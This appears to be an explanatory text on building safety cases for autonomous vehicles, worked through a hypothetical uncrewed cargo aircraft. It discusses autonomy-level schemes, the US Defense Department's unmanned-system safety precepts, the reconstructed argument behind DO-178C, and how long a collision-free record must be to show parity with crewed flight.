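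For road vehicles the usual scheme is J3016, a standard first published in 2014 by the engineering society SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, defined by who does which part of the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving within its operating domain. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system reaches a safe condition by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system has the same capabilities as a Level 4 system, but works anywhere a typical human driver could reasonably drive. The level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single journey.

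The Department of Defense guide also contains a grid that sets levels of awareness against levels of control. The reasoning behind it is that a person who no longer controls a system directly can't supply the awareness that comes with direct control. The system must therefore gather much more information, and either send it to its controller or use it itself. (The department calls the increase "exponential", but doesn't offer any measurements.)

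The guide distinguishes three levels of awareness: perceiving what is nearby, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do next. It defines the level of control as the point where the controller influences the system, which can be a single actuator, a subsystem, a whole vehicle or a group of vehicles. A controller who moves the cargo aircraft's rudder has to notice the light aircraft, realise that the paths converge and predict where they will cross. If the controller's only command is "fly to the other site", the aircraft has to do all three. One can therefore derive the required capabilities from the grid, but not how good they must be.

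The department kept two further attributes separate. One is the mode of control, which runs from remote control to full autonomy. The other is the level of authority, which measures how much of the system a controller may use, from receiving its images second-hand (level I) to full control including launch and recovery (level V). A controller with level V authority over an aircraft may still leave nearly every decision to it.

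### Rules that use levels

EASA's scheme for artificial intelligence is the clearest current example of a regulator sorting its expectations by level. It has four levels, defined by the relationship between the AI and the person using it:

- Level 0: the AI acquires and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decisions.
- Level 1: the AI assists a person who is gathering information, analysing it or making a decision.
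- Level 2: the AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight.
- Level 3: the AI performs operations with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The levels come from a roadmap that EASA published in May 2023, and the detailed guidance has followed in stages. EASA (2024) extended the guidance to Level 2, which it described as human-AI teaming. EASA (2026) released a draft for Level 3 in June, covering operations in which the user is remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

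These documents are guidance and are mostly not yet legally binding. EASA has applied its earlier papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for a particular project to fill a gap in the general rules. In November 2025 it also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the specifications prepare the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

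The level of autonomy alone doesn't determine how much evidence is needed. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI, so a Level 1 system that a pilot relies on in bad weather could need more evidence than a Level 2 system that sorts baggage.

The cargo aircraft doesn't clearly belong to one level. Its supervisor can intervene, which suggests Level 2, but he is looking after several aircraft and won't often intervene in time, which suggests Level 3. The choice matters in practice because EASA's guidance for Level 3 is newer and still a draft.

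Shipping has moved the other way. When the IMO began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018, it distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board to take control.
- Degree two: remote control, with seafarers on board.
- Degree three: remote control, with nobody on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes the decisions.

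The code that the IMO adopted in May 2026 doesn't define numbered degrees of autonomy, but it does define an autonomous ship as one that can operate without human interaction "to a varying degree". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code covers cargo ships and has applied since 1 July 2026, but it isn't mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032.

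The code requires a description of each mode of operation instead of a degree of autonomy. The description must identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software agent performs each one, who supervises it, where all these agents are, and which other systems and people take part. The mode can change during a voyage, provided the ship's documents describe the procedure and criteria for changing it.

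The code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and carrying out and monitoring the route. A ship has to meet the requirements for one of these functions only if that function is autonomous or remotely operated. For example, if a human plans the voyage and software avoids collisions, the ship has to meet the collision requirements but not the planning ones.

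No mode removes the human. Every ship must have one responsible master at any given time, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene. Crew and remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, though this is difficult in practice. The old degree four described a ship that made its own decisions, whereas the code makes a human responsible for those decisions in every case.

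The code's preamble doesn't explain why the degrees disappeared. But one of its stated principles is to address "matters at the functional level", and a single degree for the whole ship would have fit that principle poorly.

### Working the method on the cargo aircraft

Sheridan and Verplank's scale suits traffic avoidance because the main question is who decides to turn. Suppose the designers intend level 6, at which the aircraft chooses a turn and tells the supervisor in plenty of time to stop it.

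In the head-on encounter described earlier, the aircraft detects the other one fifteen seconds before impact and begins its turn two seconds later. Two seconds is not plenty of time for the supervisor, particularly if he is looking at a different aircraft. The aircraft does the whole job and then reports what it did, so it avoids this traffic at level 7, whatever the design documents state. The team could give the supervisor more time by delaying the turn, but this would reduce the thirteen seconds left to avoid the collision by the same amount.

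At level 7 the argument would look something like this:

- Claim: the aircraft avoids converging traffic without its supervisor's approval.
  - Claim: it detects other aircraft early enough. Evidence: flight trials in clear air and in haze.
  - Claim: it recognises which of them are on a collision course. Evidence: simulations using recorded traffic from the airfield.
  - Claim: it chooses a turn that avoids the collision and doesn't cause another. Evidence: simulations in which the other pilot also turns.
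  - Claim: it completes the turn with a full load and in the strongest permitted wind. Evidence: flight tests, and formal proofs about the control software.
  - Claim: it tells the supervisor what it did. Evidence: tests of the link and the display.

The level of autonomy determines what the aircraft must do, but not what counts as "early enough" or how often the aircraft may choose badly. The safety case needs numbers for both.

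The capabilities required at a single level of autonomy can vary widely, as engine failure shows. Suppose the fleet has one engine failure per 10,000 hours, or about one a year. If it flies over desert, perhaps one forced landing in 1,000 hits somebody, or one every thousand years. Over a town, perhaps one in five does, or one every five years.

The software, supervisor and level of autonomy are the same on both routes, but over the town the aircraft needs to recognise ground with no people on it, whereas it hardly needs to choose where it comes down over the desert. For the town route to be as safe as the desert route, the aircraft would have to avoid people in 199 out of every 200 forced landings that would otherwise hit them. It would probably also have to fly higher to be able to glide to a suitable place.

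ALFUS would give the two routes different levels, because the difficulty of the environment counts towards the level. But a rise in level could then mean several things, such as a harder route or a less involved supervisor. J3016 handles this better by stating the operating domain separately from the level. The IMO's code similarly requires each ship to have a defined "operational envelope" that covers where it sails, the traffic there and the weather limits.

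The level of autonomy can also change in flight. If the command link fails, the supervisor can no longer approve or veto the aircraft's actions, or be informed of them, so levels 5, 6 and 7 become impossible. An official label may not reflect this change. For instance, the Military Aviation Authority's definition of autonomous operation excludes emergency procedures, although the aircraft is most on its own when the link is lost.

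How often the engine and the link fail together depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose the link fails once every 200 flight hours, for three minutes on average, so that the fleet spends two and a half hours a year without it. If engine failures are independent of link failures, the two will coincide about once in 4,000 years. If one engine failure in ten is electrical and also stops the radio, they will coincide about once in ten years, and each time the aircraft will have to choose a landing place without anyone to approve it.

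The safety case must therefore cover the capabilities the aircraft needs without its command link as well as those it needs in normal operation. The Department of Defense guide requires the system to enter a predetermined state when it loses the command link. The IMO's code requires a ship to do so when it leaves its operational envelope, and to avoid harming people and other ships while it recovers.

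The code also describes a milder problem, a degraded state, in which one function is outside its intended conditions but the ship as a whole can still operate safely. For the cargo aircraft, an iced-over camera might put it in a degraded state if the radar can still detect traffic. If the radar fails too, the aircraft needs to land or turn back.

### Objections and replies

Levels of autonomy describe how tasks are divided between people and the system, but they don't identify hazards. A fire in the cargo hold is dangerous at any level. On a crewed flight somebody might smell the smoke, but no scheme of levels lists smelling smoke as a task, so a team that derives the required capabilities from a scheme may never think of it.

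A defender of levels can reply that they are meant to show which hazards a human used to guard against, not to replace hazard analysis. This is a good reply, but if engineers have to find the hazards first, the safety case can't be structured around the level.

Barker and colleagues give the level of autonomy a suitably smaller role. They start with a conventional hazard and risk analysis, which sets a safety target for each function. The evidence must be more rigorous for higher targets and for AI with more control, and the rigour also depends on how well existing safety standards can cope with the type of AI. Their categories for control come from an international technical report. Level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-related system. Level A2 covers AI used in such a system that can't make them, and Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still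 affect it indirectly. The type of AI matters as well as its control because a fixed-rule program and a trained neural network may have equal control over an aircraft, but the neural network is much harder to check.

A single number also hides the differences between functions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made this criticism in its July 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board reviewed department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them of little help to designers and even counterproductive. It said the studies focused on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also said they implied that engineers could design a vehicle to stay at one level for a whole mission, when in practice a system can be at several levels at once. The board advised the department to stop debating definitions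 of levels and instead consider how to divide decisions between people and machines at each level of command and each stage of a mission, and the trade-offs of each division.

The board was writing about design, whereas a safety case has to record the division of work so that a regulator can check it, however the designers reached it. Levels are a compact way to record it, which is a fair reason to use them. But a single number is still inadequate for a vehicle that changes level in flight, and this is as much of a problem for a regulator as for a designer.

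Deriving requirements from J3016 is awkward because the standard states that it doesn't provide specifications or impose requirements on driving automation. It also states that a feature isn't unsafe just because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. Under the standard, manufacturers assign levels based on what they designed a feature to do, and not by measurement. A Level 4 label therefore describes what the maker intends, and using it as evidence that the system can handle its own failures would be circular.

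A regulator can still attach duties to the levels, and J3016 lists providing a framework for specifications and technical requirements among its purposes. But the duties then come from the regulator, who has to justify them. A safety case that cites only J3016 therefore gives no source for its third step.

Because duties increase with the level of autonomy, developers also have a reason to claim a lower level. A firm that wants to avoid the evidence required for unapproved turns could add an "approve" button and pay somebody to press it. Each turn would then count as a human decision under the scheme, even if that person had no time to make one. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and recommends that authorities check whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The two-second calculation is one such check, and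 it requires little more than a stopwatch.

Many scales of autonomy are now in use, so they don't provide a single shared language. Barker and colleagues count several in shipping alone, including the IMO's degrees, the Levels of Control from 0 to 5 in British defence guidance, and a scale from 0 to 6 from the classification society Lloyd's Register. They attribute this variety to the difficulty of finding one scheme that suits every stakeholder and every present and future system. The number four means full autonomy in the IMO's degrees, high automation within a limited domain in J3016, the ability to adapt to faults in Clough's scale, and a computer that selects an action for a human to perform in Sheridan and Verplank's. A contract that requires "level 4" without naming the scheme is therefore ambiguous.

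### Assigning levels to functions

Most of these objections are weaker if the team assigns a level to each function instead of to the whole aircraft. In 2000 Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, divided the work of a human or a machine into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and proposed that each could have its own level. The IMO's code defines a "control action" with almost the same four parts.

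For the cargo aircraft, the result might look like this, with Sheridan and Verplank's levels in brackets:

| Function | Link working | Link lost | What the aircraft must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the planned route | Aircraft acts and reports (7) | Aircraft acts alone | Navigate without help from the ground |
| Avoiding traffic | Aircraft acts and reports (7) | Aircraft acts alone | Detect traffic, choose a turn and make it without approval |
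| Choosing a landing place after engine failure | Aircraft chooses, supervisor approves (5) | Aircraft chooses alone | Recognise ground with no people on it |
| Changing the route around bad weather | Aircraft offers options, supervisor decides (2) | Nobody changes the route | Recognise when to stop, and land at a prearranged site |

The supervisor can realistically approve the landing place because there is enough time. If the aircraft loses its engine at 300 metres and descends at five metres per second, it reaches the ground in a minute. Even if choosing and flying to a site takes forty seconds, the supervisor has twenty seconds to object, compared with two in the traffic encounter.

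The last row shows why a lost link shouldn't be treated as a move up the scale. The aircraft takes over the supervisor's part in three of the functions. For the fourth, the designers decided against this and gave the aircraft a simpler task that they can test more thoroughly. Assigning the aircraft a single level would hide one of the more important decisions in the design.

For each function, the table shows hazard analysts where a person is still relied on to prevent a fault from causing an accident, and for how much of the flight. It doesn't contain failure rates or detection distances, and it can't reveal a function that nobody listed.

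It also needs revising when the operation changes, even if the aircraft doesn't. The IMO's code gives the example of a remote operations centre that an authority has approved to control one ship. If the centre takes on a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. If the cargo operator gives each supervisor two more aircraft to watch, supervisors may no longer be able to judge a landing site in twenty seconds, and the function would then belong at a higher level of autonomy.

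## Building an explicit rationale from a safety guide

A team that works from levels of autonomy has only its own list of functions and ideas about what can go wrong with them. An official safety guide contains ideas from other people, some of whom have seen similar machines fail. To build an explicit-rationale argument, a team uses the guide's ideas and adds the reasons behind them.

### The precepts of 2007

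The US Department of Defense's June 2007 guide suits this approach because it already contains some of the reasons. The grid of awareness and control comes from this guide, which consists mainly of 30 safety precepts. The department defines a precept as "a basic truth, law or presumption" that should influence management, operation and design. Precepts are deliberately general, so that a project can meet each one in several ways.

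They come in three kinds:

- Six programmatic precepts (PSPs) are for managers. PSP-4, for example, asks them to address safety in every phase of the system's life.
- Five operational precepts (OSPs) are rules for using the system. Under OSP-2, people must treat it as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state.
- Nineteen design precepts (DSPs) are for engineers. Under DSP-15, a weapon must not fire until it has received at least two independent messages in the right order.

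Specialists from the armed services, NASA, NIST, industry and universities wrote the precepts. The department then compared them with more than 115 existing policies, standards and similar documents, and found that 12 of the 30 were not in its own policies or those of the services. The department also marks 22 of the precepts as applying to crewed systems, so only eight are specific to uncrewed ones.

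The guide also lists nine "top-level mishaps", which are bad outcomes that several hazards can lead to. Three involve weapons: firing them inadvertently, engaging the wrong target, and damaging the system with its own fire. The other six are abnormal movement, injury to people, damage to equipment, damage to the environment, loss of the vehicle, and collision. These overlap, since a collision can cause four of the others. The department expects most systems to have additional top-level mishaps of their own.

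An appendix contains a "clarification table" for each precept, with its scope, a rationale, examples, detailed considerations and any existing policy. The rationale is the most useful entry for a safety case, but the quality varies. DSP-9 allows safety-critical software to include only the functions it needs, and its rationale gives a proper reason, which is that leftover code might run when nobody intends it to. The department's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that reused code from earlier models and gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. DSP-7 requires safe changes of mode, and its rationale is roughly that the precept ensures modes and changes of mode are safe, which only restates the requirement. The rationale for DSP-11, on hazardous materials, is mainly that other defence policies require the same thing.

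### What the guide leaves out

If the cargo aircraft's developers ticked off all 30 of the guide's precepts, a regulator would learn little. DSP-1 requires a design that minimises the risk of mishaps in every phase of the system's life. That is nearly what the whole safety case has to prove, so claiming to have met DSP-1 just restates the conclusion.

The narrower precepts have a similar problem, because even a good rationale explains only why a precept makes sense for unmanned systems in general. The safety case has to explain why the way this team followed the precept makes this aircraft safe over this road. The department also writes that it directed every precept at one or more of the top-level mishaps, but the tables do not list which ones. The department was aware that following a precept proves little by itself, since it tells projects to verify any risk reduction they claim from doing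 so.

Some rules need less argument than others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of requirement in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. Some have tests that a vehicle passes or fails. Others are "soft", such as aiming to keep the vehicle steady in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. The regulation has no strict measure for these, so the manufacturer shows how the vehicle responds in relevant situations. General requirements need a convincing argument supported by quantified evidence. DSP-15 is close to the pass-or-fail kind, because an engineer can count the messages, but most precepts are general requirements.

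### The steps of the argument

The method has six steps:

1. Take a precept.
2. Name the mishap that it addresses.
3. State how following the precept reduces the risk of that mishap in this system.
4. List the assumptions behind that reason.
5. Name the evidence for the reason and for the assumptions.
6. After doing this for every precept, look for mishaps that no precept covers.

Most of the thinking happens in the third step, where "because the guide recommends it" isn't an acceptable answer. Sometimes there is no answer. For example, the cargo aircraft has no weapons, so DSP-15 addresses no mishap and the team can set it aside with a one-line explanation.

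### A lost link, worked through

DSP-14 requires that when the command link is unexpectedly lost or corrupted, "the UMS shall transition to a pre-determined and expected state and mode" (a UMS is an unmanned system). Suppose the cargo aircraft's designers decide that it will continue along its route, avoiding traffic by itself, and land at a prearranged site if the link hasn't returned after ten minutes.

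The second step is to name the mishap. An aircraft without a plan might keep flying until it was out of range, the first example in the department's table, and eventually come down anywhere. Pilots near the airfield would also find it harder to stay clear of an aircraft whose route nobody could predict. The team therefore names injury to people and collision as the mishaps.

In the department's other example, somebody orders an armed drone to fire, the link fails, and the drone turns for home. When the link comes back, does the drone fire?

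The cargo aircraft has a less serious version of this problem. Suppose the supervisor orders a descent over open fields and the link fails before the command arrives. If the link returns three minutes later and delivers the command, an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second has covered nine kilometres and may be above the road when it starts to descend. The department suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. If commands expire after five seconds, the aircraft can travel at most 250 metres between when the supervisor sends a command and when the aircraft starts to obey it.

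The department's own reason for the third step is that whoever controls the vehicle can anticipate what it will be doing while the link is down and when the link is restored. This reason also applies to the cargo aircraft, because the supervisor can tell the airfield where the aircraft is going and the airfield can warn local pilots.

A predictable plan can still be unsafe. For example, a plan to circle low over the airfield's runway until the link returned would be both "pre-determined" and "expected", but it would be dangerous. The table mentions moving to a safe zone, or crashing in one, as possible courses of action, but DSP-14 itself doesn't require the state to be safe, so the team has to add that claim.

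A rough calculation shows how much the plan reduces the risk of hitting somebody. The fleet loses its link about 50 times a year. Suppose two of these losses last for the rest of the flight. Without a plan, the aircraft would come down in a place nobody chose. If it hit somebody one time in 20, that would happen about once every ten years. With the plan, the aircraft can hit somebody only if the landing at the prearranged site goes wrong. If one landing in 100 goes wrong, and the chance of then hitting somebody is still one in 20, the rate falls to about once in 1,000 years.

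The reason depends on several assumptions. The aircraft must detect that the link has failed, which is harder if the link is corrupted rather than silent. It must navigate without help, but interference that blocks the link may also block satellite navigation. The prearranged site must also be clear, but if aircraft share a ground station, one fault there could cut all their links and send several of them to the same site at once.

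With evidence added, the argument looks like this:

- Claim: losing the command link doesn't make a collision or an injury on the ground unacceptably likely. Context: DSP-14.
  - Claim: the aircraft recognises a lost or corrupted link within five seconds. Evidence: tests that cut, jam and corrupt the signal in each phase of flight.
  - Claim: it then follows the stored plan, with or without satellite navigation. Evidence: flight trials, and formal proofs about the software that changes modes.
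  - Claim: the stored plan is safe on this route. Evidence: a study of traffic near the airfield and of who uses the prearranged site.
  - Claim: landings at the site go wrong no more than once in 100. Evidence: trial landings.
  - Claim: the site can take every aircraft that might arrive together. Evidence: an analysis of faults in the shared ground station.
  - Claim: the supervisor and the airfield know where the aircraft will go. Evidence: a written procedure, and exercises with the airfield.
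  - Claim: when the link returns, the aircraft ignores commands more than five seconds old. Evidence: tests that hold commands back and then release them.

DSP-14 explicitly calls for only the second supporting claim. The team had to work out the rest from the reason, with some help from the table.

The last step is to look for mishaps that the precepts miss. An obvious one for this aircraft is collision, which is on the department's list even though none of the 30 precepts mentions avoiding other traffic. DSP-3 comes closest, by requiring information that supports safe operation. DSP-8 requires a way to abort operations, and its table gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that encounters another aircraft while flying a fixed pattern. The department suggests stopping the pattern, but that only helps if somebody or something notices the traffic in time. The department encourages additional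 precepts, and the team needs one that requires the aircraft to detect and avoid converging traffic without waiting for its supervisor.

### What the revisers found missing

The department's own experts were unhappy with the 2007 text within a decade. Demmick (2015), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, a briefing from the US Navy's ordnance safety office, listed six critical gaps:

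- Definitions: the guide's definition of an unmanned system had diverged from policy, and terms such as "autonomous system" and "human control" needed definitions.
- Human control: the guide let autonomous systems take over any function and didn't ensure that a human stayed involved at any level.
- Flexible autonomy: it had no guidance on designing systems whose autonomous functions people can safely add or change as technology and policy develop.
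- Fail-safe autonomy: it had too little on how a system should notice that something is wrong and respond safely.
- Verification: it had no guidance on checking autonomous functions beyond the existing grades of rigour for software.
- Artificial intelligence: its precepts assumed pre-programmed software that does things in a predetermined order, whereas AI might behave unpredictably.

For the cargo aircraft, the most important gap is the one on fail-safe autonomy. Demmick observes that human operators routinely detect anomalies and respond to them, so a system without an operator has to do both itself. Removing the pilot leaves much the same gap in a reused safety case. He also wants the system to recover when its first response doesn't work, and cites the mid-air collision at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended to avoid each other.

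*Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) presented a draft of the revision. It described the six gaps as areas with no meaningful safety guidance or policy, and the new precepts as ones that "must be followed". The final text, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), is milder. It calls the precepts recommended and uses "should" in all of them, where the 2007 guide mostly used "shall". Britain's defence ministry made the opposite change to its safety standard two years later. The draft stated that the operator "must have the ability" to terminate a mission, whereas the final version states that the operator should be able to abort it "if appropriate and feasible".

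### The 2021 edition

The revised guide, dated August 2021, has nine programmatic, twelve operational and fifteen design precepts. The number of operational precepts more than doubled, and several of the new ones are meant to keep the operator in charge. For example, the operator should know when the system is using autonomous behaviours (OSP-6) and should be able to turn off its learning mode (OSP-11). Under DSP-13, anything the system has newly learned should not affect its safety functions until somebody has validated it.

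The department also coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where a person or simple, predictable software reviews the planned actions of more complex software and can block them. For instance, even if engineers can't verify a neural network that chooses the cargo aircraft's avoiding turns, they can verify a short conventional program that rejects any turn that would take the aircraft too low over the road.

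Loss of the command link now comes under DSP-11, which calls for a "preconfigured safe state and mode" after any safety-significant failure. The word "safe" rules out the plan to circle over the runway. The team still has to show that the plan it adopts meets the department's definition of a safe state, which is one with an acceptable level of risk for the mode and environment.

DSP-7 still covers changes of mode. Its table now advises that a system should revert to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communication for a set time, and that the display should alert the operator immediately. The cargo aircraft's ten-minute wait is consistent with this advice, but the team has to justify its length, because the aircraft can fly 30 kilometres in that time, quite possibly over the road and past the airfield.

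The list of example mishaps shrank from nine in 2007 to five, three of which are about weapons. Only abnormal operation and collision apply to the cargo aircraft. The department says the list isn't exhaustive and adds a longer list of concerns, such as inadequate awareness of the situation, but a team looking for uncovered mishaps still has fewer outcomes to start from.

The new advice on documentation comes close to recommending an explicit-rationale argument. Projects should document both adherence to the precepts and any deviation from them, "with appropriate engineering rationale". Asking for a rationale for adherence is an improvement, since people normally have to justify only breaking a rule. But the Department of Defense asks the official who accepts the risk to review and approve the rationale only where a project hasn't applied a precept. A poor reason for following a precept may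 therefore get less scrutiny than a good reason for departing from one, which gives cautious managers an incentive to comply.

### Other attempts to write out the reasons

DO-178C, civil aviation's standard for airborne software, is a far more influential guide. *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015) reports that complying with the previous edition had been the main way to get software approved for commercial aircraft for about two decades. Yet DO-178C doesn't directly explain how meeting its objectives achieves its purpose, so its safety argument is implicit.

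NASA researchers set out to write down that argument under an agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration. In his first paper on the problem, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway asked what assumptions underlie the guidance and what claims it contains about test coverage. The project itself began in 2012, and the final report, by Holloway and Graydon (2018), also called *Explicate ’78*, is 191 pages long.

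DO-178C grades software by the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most serious, to Level E, which has no objectives at all. Holloway and Graydon began with Level D and worked upwards. In outline, the Level D argument is this:

- Claim: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
  - Claim: the detailed requirements for the software are a satisfactory refinement of the requirements for the whole system.
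  - Claim: the finished code satisfies those detailed requirements.
  - Claim: the evidence for all this is trustworthy, because the developers' planning, checking, record-keeping and quality assurance were adequate.

The higher levels add stages between the requirements and the code, and then more independent checking.

They found that the argument relies heavily on things outside the standard. DO-178C assumes that a separate safety process exists and that somebody has already produced the right requirements for the system. The reconstructed argument therefore shows mainly that the code does what the requirements specify. If the requirements had the cargo aircraft circle over the runway after losing its link, software that did so could still meet every objective in DO-178C.

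Holloway and Graydon also found it difficult to discern the standard's "warrants", the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. An explicit-rationale argument requires these warrants. If two specialists struggled to find them in one of the most heavily used standards in aviation, a project team shouldn't expect to recover them quickly from a newer guide.

In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) observed that existing frameworks for automated vehicle safety arguments didn't trace their structure to any requirements, so a reader couldn't tell why an argument was structured as it was. They derived ten requirements for the argument rather than the vehicle, eight from published literature and two from the concerns of people who have to understand or assess these arguments. They didn't derive the requirements from the text of regulations.

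The most useful ones separate four kinds of argument:

- A risk argument explains how the developers reduced the risk. Everything in it must have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard.
- A confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the risk argument.
- A compliance argument shows that the developers obeyed the law.
- A conformance argument shows that they followed standards they had chosen to follow.

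Laws and standards can be hard to separate, because a law may require people to follow a standard. The remaining requirements include an introduction to the system for outsiders and an account of how uncertainty was handled in the argument.

Under this scheme, "the aircraft ignores commands more than five seconds old" belongs in the cargo aircraft's risk argument, while "we followed DSP-14" belongs in its conformance argument. An explicit rationale connects the two arguments. If the team claims to have followed a precept but nothing in the risk argument corresponds to it, the team hasn't shown that following it made the aircraft any safer.

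Loba and colleagues outline how the structure was applied in a project on automated trucks. This is decent evidence that engineers can use it, but they didn't test whether it leads to better safety arguments than other structures do.

### Why start from a guide at all?

The guide helps a team find hazards it would not have thought of. A team that builds cargo aircraft, for example, might never ask what happens when a command arrives late, because for most of the flight a late command has little effect. People who work with armed drones ask this immediately, and the guide includes their question.

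Many of the examples in the tables are useful in the same way. In one, a steering cable snapped on an uncrewed boat, which entered its preset "safe" state as designed and went round in circles until it ran out of fuel. The department suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. A designer who has read this will probably think harder about what "safe state" means for the cargo aircraft.

Writing out the reasons also exposes weak rules. Asking how DSP-14 prevents a collision makes the missing word "safe" hard to overlook. A checklist wouldn't reveal this omission, because the plan to circle over the runway satisfies the rule as written.

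The approach also helps with ALARP, because it is much easier to decide whether to go beyond good practice if the safety case records why the good practice works. For example, suppose commands expire to prevent the aircraft from executing them in the wrong place. Cutting the limit from five seconds to two then reduces the maximum error from 250 metres to 100. The team can weigh that gain against the disadvantage of rejecting more genuine commands on a slow link.

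Unlike the other two approaches, this one doesn't require a human baseline or a scheme of autonomy levels. A team can start on the first day of design, before it has anything to measure.

### Invented reasons and inherited omissions

A team that has to follow a precept anyway will usually find a reason for it. The safety case is often written after the design, so an engineer may have invented the stated rationale just to complete a form. Even honest people can end up inventing reasons when they reconstruct someone else's rationale, because they tend to guess when the original warrant is hard to discern.

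A safety case can justify following a precept for a reason other than the original one, provided the evidence supports that reason. The Department of Defense wanted DSP-14 partly so that controllers would know what a drone's weapons were doing. The cargo team relies on it to keep light aircraft out of the way, which the department may never have had in mind.

Regulators should worry about a reason that no test could refute. Before running any trials, the team can reduce this risk by writing down what result would disprove the reason. Suppose the reason is that the airfield will warn local pilots before the aircraft arrives. If an exercise shows that the warning takes five minutes, and the aircraft can lose its link three minutes from the airfield, the reason is false and the plan has to change.

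Omissions are a more serious problem. A project that relied only on the 2007 guide would have inherited all six of Demmick's gaps, and the guide was not replaced for fourteen years. The current edition will have gaps too. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that American defence procurement still has no structured way to write and test "negative requirements", which state what a system must never do. They propose deriving these from hazards and policy and tracing each one through the design to a test. For the cargo aircraft, one might be that it must never descend over the road except in an emergency.

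The sixth step is meant to catch omissions, but it can do so only if the team has done its own hazard analysis to compare with the precepts. The comparison can reveal hazards that the guide doesn't cover, as it did with traffic avoidance. It can also turn up precepts that match no hazard in the analysis. These may be irrelevant, or the analysts may have missed something, as they might have missed the late command. The guide is therefore a valuable check on the team's analysis, but it would be a mistake to let it determine the top-level structure of the safety case.

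### Conformity and safety

A system conforms to a guide if it and its developers have met the guide's requirements. It is safe if its risk is acceptable in its intended use. For example, the plan to circle over the runway conforms to DSP-14 but isn't safe.

The reverse can also happen. DSP-8 in the 2007 guide requires that an authorised person or controller be able to abort the system's operations and return it to a safe state, if possible. Suppose the cargo aircraft begins a turn to avoid a light aircraft, and its supervisor, who has just looked up, sees an unplanned manoeuvre and aborts it. The cargo aircraft would return to its collision course. The designers might reasonably block the abort command until the light aircraft had passed. On a strict reading this departs from the precept, but it probably makes the cargo aircraft safer, and a team that argues from reasons can explain why.

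It isn't even clear how much conformity contributes to safety in general. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway point out that people often argue, usually implicitly, that software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to a standard. Software in aviation and similar industries has a good safety record, but little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what working would mean. That record might be due to the standards, or to careful engineers who would have done most of the same things without them.

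Developers may also fill in the guide instead of thinking about hazards. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, warns of a "checklist" mentality in which developers merely claim to have met the rules. The 2007 guide somewhat encourages this, because PSP-5 makes compliance with the precepts a topic for every formal review. Developers with 30 entries to complete before a deadline are likely to fill them all in, whether or not they have thought through the hazards.

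Requiring a reason for each entry makes this harder but not impossible. "Following this precept reduces the risk of collision by ensuring safe changes of mode" is phrased as a reason but contains almost no information. A reviewer can catch many such sentences by imagining them in the safety case for a different machine, such as an uncrewed boat. If the reason would fit just as well there, the team hasn't yet explained anything about the cargo aircraft.

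## Can equivalence with humans be shown by evidence?

Good reasons can justify a rule about lost links, but they can't show that an uncrewed aircraft collides no more often than a crewed one. The obvious way to support a claim about a rate is to fly the aircraft and count the collisions, but serious collisions are so rare that the fleet has to fly for a very long time before a record without any provides much evidence.

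### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the uncrewed cargo aircraft had exactly the crewed rate of one serious collision per 100,000 flight hours. In 300,000 hours, the fleet would have three on average. If collisions are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Flying 300,000 hours without a collision would therefore give 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below the crewed one. In general, the number of collision-free hours needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the target rate. At 10,000 hours a year, the cargo fleet would need 30 years.

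If one collision occurs in that time, the team has to extend the trial until the chance of *at most one* collision at the crewed rate falls to 5%. If x is the number of collisions expected at that rate, the condition is e⁻ˣ(1 + x) = 0.05. This gives x = 4.74, or about 474,000 hours, which would take 47 years. A second collision would raise the total to 63 years.

To have a good chance of proving parity by counting collisions, a team needs an aircraft much safer than the crewed one. An aircraft with exactly the crewed collision rate has only a 5% chance of passing the test by flying 300,000 hours without a collision. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

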